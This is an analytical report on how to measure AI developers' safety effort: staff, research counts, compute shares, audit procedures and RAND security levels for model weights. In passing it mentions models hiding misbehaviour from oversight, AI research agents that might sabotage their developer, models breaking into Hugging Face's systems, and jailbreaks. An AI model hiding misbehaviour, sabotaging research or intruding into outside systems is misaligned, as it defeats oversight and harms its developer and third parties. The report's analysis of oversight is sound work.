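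American accounting rules require a company to report its total spending on research and development, but they don't require it to separate safety from capability. Unless the company volunteers the split, the total combines the salaries of people who study deception in models with those of people who make the models more capable. The total may not include the pay of security staff, because companies often book the people who protect their networks as a general administrative expense.

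An outsider can still use the prospectus to estimate what a given number of employees cost. Dividing $3.152 billion by 5,300 employees gives about $595,000 each for six months. The true average was probably higher, since a company growing this fast must have had fewer employees in the spring than in September. If security staff cost as much as their colleagues, a team making up 5 to 10% of the workforce would have cost between $158 million and $315 million over the half-year.

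It also shows how quickly total personnel spending has grown. Anthropic spent more on personnel in those six months than Epoch AI estimates it spent on staff and other costs combined in all of 2025. Its monthly personnel costs therefore more than doubled, so safety's share of them would have fallen even if the safety payroll had doubled.

A prospectus is written for investors, who may regard safety work as a cost, so a company stresses different things there than in a blog post about safety. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible, and played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. If he is right, a company with a large safety budget would have reason to mention it briefly to shareholders and at length to the public. A figure that appeared in both places under the same definition would therefore be unusually good evidence.

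### Counting published research

Outsiders can count published research without the companies' help. In January, Finke (2026) did this for three developers in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* A program collected the titles and dates of 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which begins in 2023. Finke then used one of Google's Gemini models to estimate from each title how likely the work was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke counted an item as safety if the estimated probability for safety was above one half, and fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

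The share was rising at OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, at Google DeepMind. It was falling at Anthropic, which Finke calls the biggest surprise in the data. Finke concludes that Anthropic owes its reputation as the safety company mostly to its work around 2023, and that someone judging only by recent output might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally.

There are too few data to rank the three companies. OpenAI has 59 posts over ten years, or about six a year. If half of its research were about safety, chance alone would typically move the share in a given year up or down by about 20 percentage points. The margins of error for the three companies overlap or nearly do. Rounding adds another error. If the model assigns each of ten titles a 40% chance of being about safety, about four of them probably are, but Finke's method counts none.

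The items aren't comparable either, because some are posts on the front page of a company's website and others are entries in an index of papers. Finke also thinks that OpenAI sets a higher bar for a post than Anthropic does. Anthropic's decline may have occurred only because its product teams began to write more. A reader of the forum version of Finke's study pointed out, and Finke agreed, that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment website, which the program had not searched.

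Another reader raised the more serious objection that frontier developers rarely publish research that would help a rival build a better model. Many do publish safety work, even when it is commercially useful. Finke had assumed that successful capability research would come out after about six months, but the reader replied that most of it is never published.

The effect on the safety share can be very large. Suppose a company carries out 1,000 research projects and 100 of them are about safety. It publishes half of the safety projects and one in twenty of the others. The public sees 50 safety papers and 45 other papers, so safety seems to be 53% of the research when it is really 10%. In general,

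published odds = true odds × (p_safety ÷ p_other)

where the odds are the number of safety projects divided by the number of other projects, and each p is the probability that the company publishes a project of that kind.

Selective publication can also distort trends. If the same company used to publish one in ten of its other projects, the public would have seen 50 safety papers and 90 others, a safety share of 36%. The rise from 36% to 53% would then come entirely from greater secrecy about capabilities. OpenAI's rising share could have this cause, and readers couldn't tell from the titles. Google DeepMind's safety share is biased downward instead, because the company also publishes a lot of science that has little to do with its Gemini models.

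Finke describes the study as an accurate measurement of something with a dubious connection to what matters. That seems right, because the study measures what companies choose to publish. Publishing has some value, since other developers can use the safety research, but a company could raise its score by splitting one safety project into five short posts.

### When AI does the research

Counts of staff measure effort well only while people do most of the work. In August 2026, interactive AI agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour an employee worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). An agent's hour isn't equivalent to a person's, but the ratio shows how much a headcount can leave out. Suppose that 5% of a company's staff work on safety, and its agents work six hours for each human hour. With that same headcount, safety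 gets about 2.4% of all hours if 2% of the agents' hours go to it, and about 9.3% if 10% do.

Some protections already run with very little human work. Anthropic has a system that examines what its agents have done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, of which about 50 go to a human reviewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Doubling the number of reviewers might raise that to 100, but a better automatic filter could do far more good without adding staff.

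The same article describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal chats and other documents for July, and sorted them into a tree of 542 nodes, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried out the tasks. A separate Claude model then rated each kind of task on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, the AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise.

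Claude was not fully autonomous in any kind of work, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it. The share that Claude led rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models did the rating, so a systematic error in how Claude judges its own part would affect the whole estimate. Such an error would probably affect both months, though, so it would be unlikely to explain the rise. Anthropic also wants its promised outside evaluators to monitor such measures.

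The estimate still doesn't show how much faster the research goes. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objects to measuring the fraction of work done by AI, because having AI changes what work a company does. If agents run a thousand experiments that no one would have bothered with before, the share of work led by AI goes up, but the research may hardly speed up. For safety, it would be more useful to measure the AI-led share of safety work and capability work separately. If agents take over capability research first, a steady ratio of safety staff to capability staff would hide a growing difference in what the two groups get done.

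*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) defines 14 metrics, including a survey of researchers on how much AI speeds up their work. A company could compare the answers of its safety teams with those of its pretraining teams. Chan and colleagues write that safety may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure, especially if models hide their misbehaviour.

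Their staffing metric covers the number and seniority of a company's AI researchers and how much their performance varies, which one might estimate from salaries or compute budgets. They consider the metric fairly easy for companies to track and feasible for outsiders to estimate from public sources. A fall in the number of researchers suggests that AI has taken over part of the work, and it may leave fewer people to notice when the AI gets something wrong.

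Measuring how researchers spend their time helps show whether they are checking AI's work less thoroughly. Software would automatically record the hours they spend on each activity, including oversight of AI, which Chan and colleagues define as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. Suppose a company has 200 researchers who spend 10% of their time on oversight, the equivalent of 20 full-time people. A year later it has 150 researchers who spend 30% of their time on oversight, the equivalent of 45. The time spent on oversight has more than doubled, but if the AI agents now produce five times as much work that needs checking, each unit of that work gets less than half as much oversight time as before.

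Chan and colleagues call the difference between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves the "oversight gap". This is close to the required-level claim, but time records capture only the oversight achieved. They are also hard to collect, because someone must build the software and employees may object on privacy grounds. According to Wilmers and colleagues, even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Many now spend time building tools to keep track of the agents, which is partly safety work, though their job titles would not show it.

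Chan and colleagues also propose tracking the capital share, which is spending on compute as a percentage of all spending on AI research and development. A rising share could mean that AI is replacing researchers, but the share also rises when a company buys more chips. Epoch AI's figures give a rough minimum for 2025: even if all staff and other costs had gone to research, compute would have made up 59% of research spending at Anthropic, 51% at MiniMax and 60% at Z.ai. The true shares were higher, because some of those costs must have been for sales and administration. A count of safety staff therefore leaves out more than half of what these companies spend on research, and safety's share of compute can be quite different from its share of staff. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated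 Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

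## Measuring the share of compute that goes to safety

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety compute in July 2023. It announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and said that over the next four years it would dedicate to this problem 20% of the compute it had secured so far. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing people who knew the team's work, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips and that the team had never received close to the promised 20%.

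OpenAI could have kept this promise while devoting very little of its compute to safety. The words "secured to date" fixed the amount in 2023, while OpenAI's total compute kept growing. OpenAI has since disclosed its computing capacity in units of electrical power, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts it at 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. A fifth of the 2023 capacity is 0.04 gigawatts. If OpenAI had set aside exactly that much and held it steady, safety's share of capacity would have fallen to about 7% by the end of 2024 and 2% by the end of 2025. Its share of the actual computing would have been lower still, because newer chips do more computing per watt. The amount would have been larger if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, but readers could not tell whether it did.

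The wording left the timing open too. OpenAI could have given the problem little compute at first and caught up in 2026 and 2027, so an outsider could hardly have proved a breach before July 2027. Because the company promised the compute to a problem rather than a team, it could also have counted compute that other staff used for related work. A promise that outsiders could check would set a share of current compute for each quarter and define the work that counts.

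### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic published a measurement in September 2026. It tracked compute partly because it considered compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Epoch AI notes that cloud companies own virtually all the chips that Anthropic and OpenAI use. Total compute is therefore verifiable, because the cloud companies have their own records of how many chips each developer rents. But those records don't show whether the chips were used for safety research.

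Between 13 and 20 July, about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety research, according to IT之家. The research and development total excludes compute used to serve customers. Anthropic calls the 6% a conservative estimate because it leaves out work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the separate compute that runs its safety classifiers, which check for dangerous content.

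Anthropic gave another figure, about 12%, for safety's share of the research and development that AI itself carries out. If this work is part of the same total and uses a fraction x of research compute, safety gets 0.12x from it. That cannot exceed the 0.06 safety gets altogether, so x is at most one half. If x were a fifth, safety would get 12% of that fifth and only 4.5% of the rest. The most likely explanation for the lower share is that the rest includes big training runs, which use an enormous amount of compute for capability. The 12% figure also suggests that Anthropic's safety researchers are not behind in using AI agents, although one week of data is weak evidence for that.

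A single week can be unrepresentative. Suppose that safety research uses 6 units of compute every week, while capability research uses 94 units during a large training run and 54 after it ends. Safety's share is 6% in the first case and 10% in the second, though the safety work is the same. Anthropic published its figure about two months after the week in question, so it could have looked at several weeks and picked one, though there is no sign that it did. Averaging over a quarter would remove most of the week-to-week variation, and having an auditor draw the dates at random would prevent a company from choosing a favorable week.

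Calculating a growth ratio would require a second measurement soon, because total compute is growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute fleet grew about 4.5-fold during 2025.

Anthropic also warns that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't measure the whole safety effort. For example, a researcher can learn much about how a model deceives people by running small experiments on a finished model. A company could therefore raise its share by choosing safety projects that use a lot of compute over smaller ones that would teach it more. In Gan's model of how to divide compute, safety's share directly sets how fast researchers learn, but in practice their progress also depends on which projects use the compute.

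Anthropic expects its numbers to change if developers agree to slow down together. According to IT之家, it calls the measurements a prototype and says that comparing companies would require common methods and independent verification. OpenAI's best-known figure on safety compute illustrates the need for both.

### OpenAI's 20% overhead

In August 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI introduced a new monitoring system for its riskiest work. *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the system adds about 20% to the compute cost of whatever it covers, and that OpenAI says it will not bill customers for this. This figure is unrelated to the 20% figure from 2023, and it doesn't mean that OpenAI puts three times as much into safety as Anthropic.

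OpenAI's figure measures the compute used to run a protection, while Anthropic's measures the compute used for research that may lead to better protections later. Since Anthropic leaves its classifiers out of the 6%, it could double the compute it uses to check for misuse without changing that figure.

They also divided by different totals. An overhead is something added on top, so if the monitoring covered all of OpenAI's compute, it would take 20 units for every 120, or 16.7%. It covers only the riskiest work. If that work makes up a fraction f of OpenAI's compute before monitoring, then

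monitoring's share of all compute = 0.2f ÷ (1 + 0.2f)

This comes to about 2% if the system covers a tenth of the compute and about 9% if it covers half. An outsider who doesn't know f cannot convert the overhead into a share of anything Anthropic reports.

If monitoring always uses 20% as much compute as the work it covers, it grows as fast as that work, and its growth ratio is 1 whether or not the monitors catch anything. OpenAI pays for the monitoring itself, so it has some reason to save money by covering less work. The extent of the coverage would therefore be more informative than the 20% overhead.

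### How to produce a figure that an auditor can check

Both companies' numbers depend on choices that only they could make. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out a procedure that would leave records for an outside auditor to check. Dean and Larsen designed it to support a slowdown in which companies move compute from capability research to customers and safety, but it would also produce most of the information needed to calculate a safety share.

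The company begins by logging every job that runs on its chips. The entry for a research job records its owner, the type of chip, the time, the number of chip-hours, and the code and data it used. It also links to the AI agent that started the job and to any further jobs and agents that the job started. Agents now launch much of the work, and without these links a job labelled as a safety test could start fifty training experiments that nobody connects with it. The entry for a customer's request records the account, the model, the amount of text and whether the company later trains on the result. It also includes the conversation, unless the company has agreed with the customer not to keep it.

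An hour on one chip can do more computing than an hour on another, so the company next converts its chip-hours to a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI does this for its own estimates by comparing the chips' rated speeds in 8-bit calculations per second. By that measure, a newer Nvidia chip, the GB200, counts as 2.53 H100s and Amazon's Trainium2 as about 0.66. Suppose a company runs its safety research for 10,000 hours on H100s and its capability research for 90,000 hours on GB200s. Safety's share is 10% of the raw hours but only 4.2% after conversion. Without this step, safety's share would look much larger than it is at companies that give their safety teams older chips. Real jobs never reach the rated speed, and the shortfall varies, so companies have some room to choose ratios that flatter them. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the ratios they use.

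Then people and AI models sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. Dean and Larsen count a job as capability work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering data, training more capable models, and any internal use of AI that helps with these. They admit they can't give a crisp definition, but they think it doesn't need to be exact as long as nobody can use the compute outside the category to advance capabilities much.

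Westover and Sheffield, who worked on the boundary in more detail, point out that counting everything an AI company does as capability work would be a simple definition that no company could get round. They prefer a narrower definition because it lets companies use the remaining compute for safety, and because giving outsiders access to models spreads power and information. They also treat jobs that need little compute as negligible, which saves the auditor a lot of arguments. If the boundary proves too hard to enforce, they suggest dropping the exceptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development. This would suit a rule that limits capability research, but it would make the safety share impossible to measure, since safety research would be counted as capability work.

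The company must also estimate how much of its compute is idle, including spare machines kept ready in case others fail, machines that are down, and new racks not yet in use. If the company leaves jobs out of the log, the chips that ran them will look idle, so an unusually large idle share is a reason for an auditor to look closer.

The next step is publication, perhaps every two weeks. Dean and Larsen ask for the allocation, an overview of the method, the discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve, and an estimated error rate. They also ask for descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from outside the capability category, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they use. A sample of this size would probably reveal a large fraud but could easily miss a small one. If a tenth of the compute reported outside the capability category really went to capability work, the chance that none of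 the 30 projects would be capability work is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If only a fiftieth did, the chance would be about 55%. The sample helps only if the descriptions are accurate, so someone other than the project's managers should check them.

Finally, a third-party auditor verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want the disclosure to appear where misreporting carries a penalty. They would start with the safety framework that a developer publishes under California's SB 53, and move as soon as possible to financial disclosures or a regulation with strong enforcement. They think such a requirement would lead companies to check their own disclosures thoroughly, because chief executives and boards would want to avoid signing something false.

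In the version on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) give examples of what a company might publish before and after moving compute away from capability research.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the results used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capability research and development | 64% | 19% |
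| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capability work takes 66% before the change and 20% after it, because the change adds the customer conversations that feed into training. The percentages are illustrative, not measurements of any company, but "other research and development" in the "before" column is 5.9% of all research and development, close to Anthropic's 6%.

### Hidden compute and mislabelled work

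Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability work from January 2027 would delay an explosive, self-reinforcing rise in AI capabilities by a year. A company under such a cap would have a strong incentive to cheat, and they think their basic procedure isn't robust enough to withstand it. They worry most about the use of compute outside the company and capability work labeled as something else, partly because both can happen without any intent to deceive.

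A company's compute log can be complete and correct but still omit capability work, for example if the company pays a contractor to produce training data on the contractor's own chips. Even an honest company has to decide which chips to count as its own. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their own services. Epoch AI counts the chips that run those services as Anthropic's, because Anthropic pays for them, and estimates that they made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. It doesn't count the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models as OpenAI's. Including them could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%, which would lower a safety share of 4% to 3.2% with no change in the company's behaviour.

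Outside estimates of a company's total compute provide only a rough check. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Another estimate, based on OpenAI's cloud spending, is 1.64 million. The two estimates agree well, but a company could hide a few hundred thousand chips within that range. The evidence about Anthropic is less consistent. Its reported cloud spending in 2025 was about 42% of OpenAI's, while an OpenAI memo to investors put its data-centre capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips and a late burst of growth could explain the difference. An auditor with access to rental contracts could estimate compute much more accurately, but contracts in the developer's name wouldn't reveal a contractor's chips either.

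Mislabelling is the more serious problem for a safety share because the safety category is so small. If a company moved 2 of the 64 points of capability research in the "before" column to "other", the capability figure would fall by only 3%, but the "other" figure would rise by half, from 4% to 6%. Dean and Larsen recommend that each report state that the company isn't doing capability work on outside compute or under other labels, so that a company hiding such work would have to lie rather than just leave it out. The proposal lists two remaining risks, that executives could be willing to lie and that staff could conspire without their leaders' knowledge.

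Dean and Larsen argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. They published the proposal quickly and say they are not very confident in any of its details, so the figure is best treated as a target. An error of that size would be acceptable for enforcing a limit on capability research but far too large for measuring a safety share. If the error were 6% of all compute, the company in the example could report 58% for capability research instead of the true 64%, which is about a tenth too low. But if it moved those 6 points to "other", it would report 10% for that category instead of the true 4%, which is two and a half times too high. An auditor would need an error well under 4 points to be confident that a company had doubled its safety research from 4% to 8%.

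The capability figure is worth watching as well as the safety figure. A company can easily inflate a small category such as safety, but it would have to hide a great deal of work to make a large one such as capability look much smaller.

### One company at 4%, 8% and 15%

A company with perfect records could still report very different safety shares. Suppose the company in the "before" column devotes all of its "other research and development" to safety, which is a generous assumption because the category can also include narrow product work. Suppose too that 19 of its 64 points of capability research go into the final training runs of models for release, and the rest into experiments. The company then uses 4 of every 100 units of compute for safety research and 4 for classifiers that check for misuse.

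| What counts as safety | Share of all compute | Share of research and development | Share of research and development without final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 4 ÷ 100 = 4% | 4 ÷ 68 = 5.9% | 4 ÷ 49 = 8.2% |
| Safety research and misuse classifiers | 8 ÷ 100 = 8% | 8 ÷ 72 = 11.1% | 8 ÷ 53 = 15.1% |

All six figures are correct. In the lower row, the classifiers count toward both the safety figure and the total, because the total that the company divides by has to include everything in the safety figure.

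A critic would probably quote 4% and the company's press office 15%, and both could defend their choice. Leaving out classifiers ignores a real protection against misuse, but the compute they need, like the number of content moderators, depends mostly on how many customers the company has. Final training runs could reasonably be left out too, because they are so large and irregular that they make the share jump from month to month. But a company uses these runs to turn research into a more capable model, so a measure that omits them misses much of what safety has to keep up with.

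The table also shows that two companies can report the same number but calculate it differently. One might get 8% by counting its classifiers as safety and dividing by all its compute, and another by leaving them out and dividing by research compute, excluding final training runs. If both had the allocation in the example, they would be equally committed to safety.

Anthropic's 6% belongs in the top row and the middle column, since it covers safety research without classifiers as a share of research and development. Converting it to a share of all compute requires knowing how much of the company's compute goes to research. In Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's spending, research made up about 60% of compute costs in 2025. If the same split held in July 2026, safety research used about 3.6% of all compute. This conversion is rough because the split has probably changed since 2025 and the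 price of compute may differ between research and other uses.

A company could publish a table of its whole compute allocation instead of a single percentage, so that outsiders wouldn't have to guess. Readers could then calculate whichever share they needed, and they could spot a change of definition between two dates because compute would suddenly move from one row to another.

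## Reading disclosed security levels

A disclosed security level is a claim about the protection itself, unlike a figure for staff, money or compute. Developers and their critics usually state these levels on the scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), or on a company's own similar scale.

### What each level must withstand

To build the scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. Many are familiar, such as cracking a password or attacking software that nobody has updated. Others need no hacking, such as bribing an employee, getting a spy hired or breaking in with weapons. Attackers have used the vast majority of the 38 against real targets.

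RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by their skills and resources, and the experts scored how feasible each attack would be for each class. Each of the five security levels corresponds to one class, and a system has that level if it can probably stop attackers of that class.

| Level | Attackers it must withstand | Examples of the measures RAND expects |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Login with a second proof of identity, regular software updates |
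| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; security reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-backed groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
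| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use; eight independent layers |

Each level also includes all the measures of the levels below it. A defence against an attack belongs to the lowest level whose attackers could carry out that attack. Eight of the 38 attacks are probably too hard for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for states, so a company that worries only about criminals can ignore them.

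A company's security level is that of the weakest route to its model weights. If it has excellent defences around its main servers but keeps a second copy of the weights somewhere less secure, a thief will take the second copy. Averaging the strength of its defences against different kinds of attack would therefore overstate its security level.

The word "probably" also matters because RAND's feasibility scores refer to a single operation, and the chance that at least one succeeds grows with the number of attempts. If a company has a 95% chance of stopping each attack and 20 gangs try independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The definition of SL5 is even weaker, since it requires only a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations. In 2024, RAND thought nobody could yet meet even that standard.

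The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. A claim to SL2 therefore has a fairly clear meaning, but two well-informed people could disagree about whether the same system is at SL4.

### Ideas are harder to guard than weights

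RAND's 2024 scale covers only the theft of weights. A company's methods for building better models can be just as valuable to a rival, so *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the scale to cover these methods. It cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, someone who stole two years of progress could train a model that performs equally well with an eighth of the compute.

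Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways in which such insights can leak, and define five insight security levels for the same five classes of attacker. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes and can stay on a few guarded servers, but an insight may fit into a few lines of code and also exists in chat messages, documents and researchers' heads. An employee can give it away in casual conversation at a conference. The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means telling people only what their work requires. This interferes with research much more than guarding a file does. Protection at the two highest levels may involve restricting researchers' travel and shielding rooms against eavesdropping, and companies may need the government's help.

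A company can choose different security levels for its weights and its insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for level 4 for its weights but only level 2 for its insights. If that company advertised only the level 4, its claim would be true, but a rival with enough compute could take the insights and train a similar model without the weights.

### The draft standard for SL5

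RAND outlined SL5 without working out how a company would build it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is a first attempt to do so, written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from frontier developers. Its acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO) and Anthropic's deputy CISO, although the draft says that this doesn't imply endorsement. The web edition, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which the group updated on 4 June, has 43 controls in ten families, such as access control, personnel security and supply chain risk. The standard is meant to enable developers to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

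A company that implemented all 43 controls would still not have reached SL5. The draft concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff, and leaves most ordinary security measures to existing standards.

It assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public, and who spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation. To withstand that attacker, a company would develop its models on a network with no outside connection. Inside that network, it would keep the most sensitive weights in separate enclaves that physically limit how fast data can leave. The limit would slow down a thief who had beaten every other defence. If an enclave let out one megabyte per second, two terabytes of weights would take about 23 days to copy.

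Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a private company can vet its employees well enough without the government. Today's AI chips also lack some of the necessary features, which chip makers would need years to develop.

### What the developers say about themselves

Anthropic uses its own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and introduced ASL-3 in May 2025 together with its model Claude Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The safety framework then in force, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". This requirement covered attacks by criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and employees, much as SL3 does. It left out state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, as well as about ten other groups with the resources of a state.

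Anthropic has since separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the two side by side, and only the industry column mentions a RAND level. The table below compares this policy with the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Developer | Level it says it has | Level it plans or recommends | Capability that triggers it |
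|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ASL-3 | For itself, ASL-3 or better | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making chemical or biological weapons |
| | | For the industry, roughly SL4 | Help for well-resourced teams in creating new weapons of this kind, or AI that can automate or greatly speed up AI research |
| OpenAI | No RAND level; a "High" standard of its own that doesn't name the attackers it must stop | A stricter "Critical" standard, still to be defined | For example, fully automated AI research, or finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help |
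| Google DeepMind | None stated | Controls "generally aligned" with SL2 to SL4, as a recommendation | SL4 when people have largely left the AI research loop, SL3 slightly before that |

None of the three companies states in these documents which RAND level it has reached. Even if one claimed to be "aligned with SL3", that could mean it had installed all the measures on RAND's list, or that it had installed some and considered the rest unnecessary. It could also mean the company had looked at its defences as a whole and concluded that a criminal gang would probably fail. RAND allows this flexibility, calling its lists "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and nobody certifies companies as meeting SL3.

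A company can also adopt individual measures from a higher security level than the one it meets overall. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a blog post from spring 2026, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes allowing only approved programs to run on the company's machines, a control on RAND's SL4 list. The company also limits how much data can leave, but it does this through the network, while SL4 calls for hardware limits. Both measures are improvements, but they don't put the company at SL4.

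An audited result requires much more. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven American systems for enforcing security rules, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. For the most dangerous AI, it outlines a scheme in which the developer submits a security plan, the regulator inspects the premises, and government experts try to break in. A company that fails faces penalties or has to suspend operations. The paper rates self-regulation, which is how AI developers work now, as the weakest of its four options for both security and likely compliance.

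Anthropic's 2025 policy called for independent tests by recognised experts and an audit of a sample of the security controls, but the findings went to the company's management. The chief executive and another senior employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decided whether the company had met ASL-3. About once a year, an outside firm was to check only whether Anthropic had followed its procedures. An outsider could therefore learn that Anthropic had judged itself to be at ASL-3, and roughly how it had reached that judgment, but not how many of the testers' attacks had worked.

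### Outside estimates

Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, gave the best-known outside estimate in a talk published on 30 May 2025 (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). She thought most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, while a few might have begun on parts of SL4 and some were still much lower. She said this was her own estimate and that no company had stated it publicly. She gave no criteria or scores and did not say which companies were at which level.

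Her work puts her in contact with the people who run security at these companies, so her estimate is better informed than most. But she also leads a campaign for stronger security and was encouraging her audience to support it. She mentioned in the talk that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops. RAND's SL2 measures rule this out, so a developer where this happened had not fully met SL2.

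About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the frontier developers at roughly SL3. This is perhaps half a level above the earlier estimate, but the difference could easily reflect more generous scoring rather than better security, because the estimates come from different people and neither published a method. Both estimates place the developers below SL4, and nothing in the companies' own documents contradicts this.

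### Meeting a level by narrowing it

A company can reach a security level by strengthening its defences or by lowering the level's requirements. Anthropic changed the ASL-3 requirements on 14 May 2025, shortly before announcing that it had implemented ASL-3.

Version 2.2 of the policy excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state from the standard, which had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". A footnote defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has continuing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access to them. The definition depends on access, so an engineer with no skill at espionage is a sophisticated insider if they can request to use such a system. The standard still covered employees without that access, unless they worked for a state.

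Anthropic explained the change in the policy's changelog. ASL-3 was a response to two dangers, the first being that a model could help many people with little training make weapons. Anthropic argued that large numbers of people were more likely to get an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably gets past the safeguards) than through theft, and that the relatively few employees who could steal the weights did not change the risk much. The second danger was that AI that automates research might sabotage the company from within, which would not require theft. On its website, Anthropic calls the change a minor revision.

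The argument about sabotage is sound. The argument about weapons is weaker, because a thief could publish the weights and give everyone the model without its safeguards. That argument then depends on how few employees could steal the weights, and the policy gives no number. RAND also points out that defences against insiders protect against outsiders who pose as employees or take over their devices. ASL-3 still requires Anthropic to stop criminal hackers, including a gang that has stolen an engineer's login, but it doesn't require Anthropic to stop the engineer from stealing the weights.

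Anthropic's defences may not have weakened that day. In October 2024 it published plans to require more than one person to approve access to the weights and to replace permanent access with temporary access. Both measures make theft by insiders harder, and in Version 2.2 Anthropic promised to strengthen such protections further. But the ASL-3 label now guaranteed less. RAND's SL3 covers disgruntled employees, with no exception for those who work near the weights, so someone who reads "ASL-3" as "SL3" now credits the company with more protection than it claims.

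Companies can also narrow a security level by excluding a kind of attack. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped requiring protection against distillation at ASL-2, the level below ASL-3. Distillation means training a new model on another model's answers, which copies much of its ability without needing its weights. The company reasoned that models at that level were not yet dangerous enough for this to matter.

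A company might also protect only the models that customers can use. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that some of the riskiest models never leave the company, including versions without any training to refuse, which testers use, and versions that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. OpenAI's framework requires extra protection for models still in development only once they have reached, or are about to reach, its "Critical" threshold. An outsider comparing two claims, or one company's claims at two dates, should list the attackers, models and places each claim covers, and compare those lists before comparing the labels.

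### What leaks and breaches prove

Break-ins and leaks offer a test that doesn't depend on the companies' own descriptions. The following cases at developers are public.

- In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to reports cited in *Closing the AI Security Gap*.
- RAND counts at least one case by early 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked for good. It cites press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.
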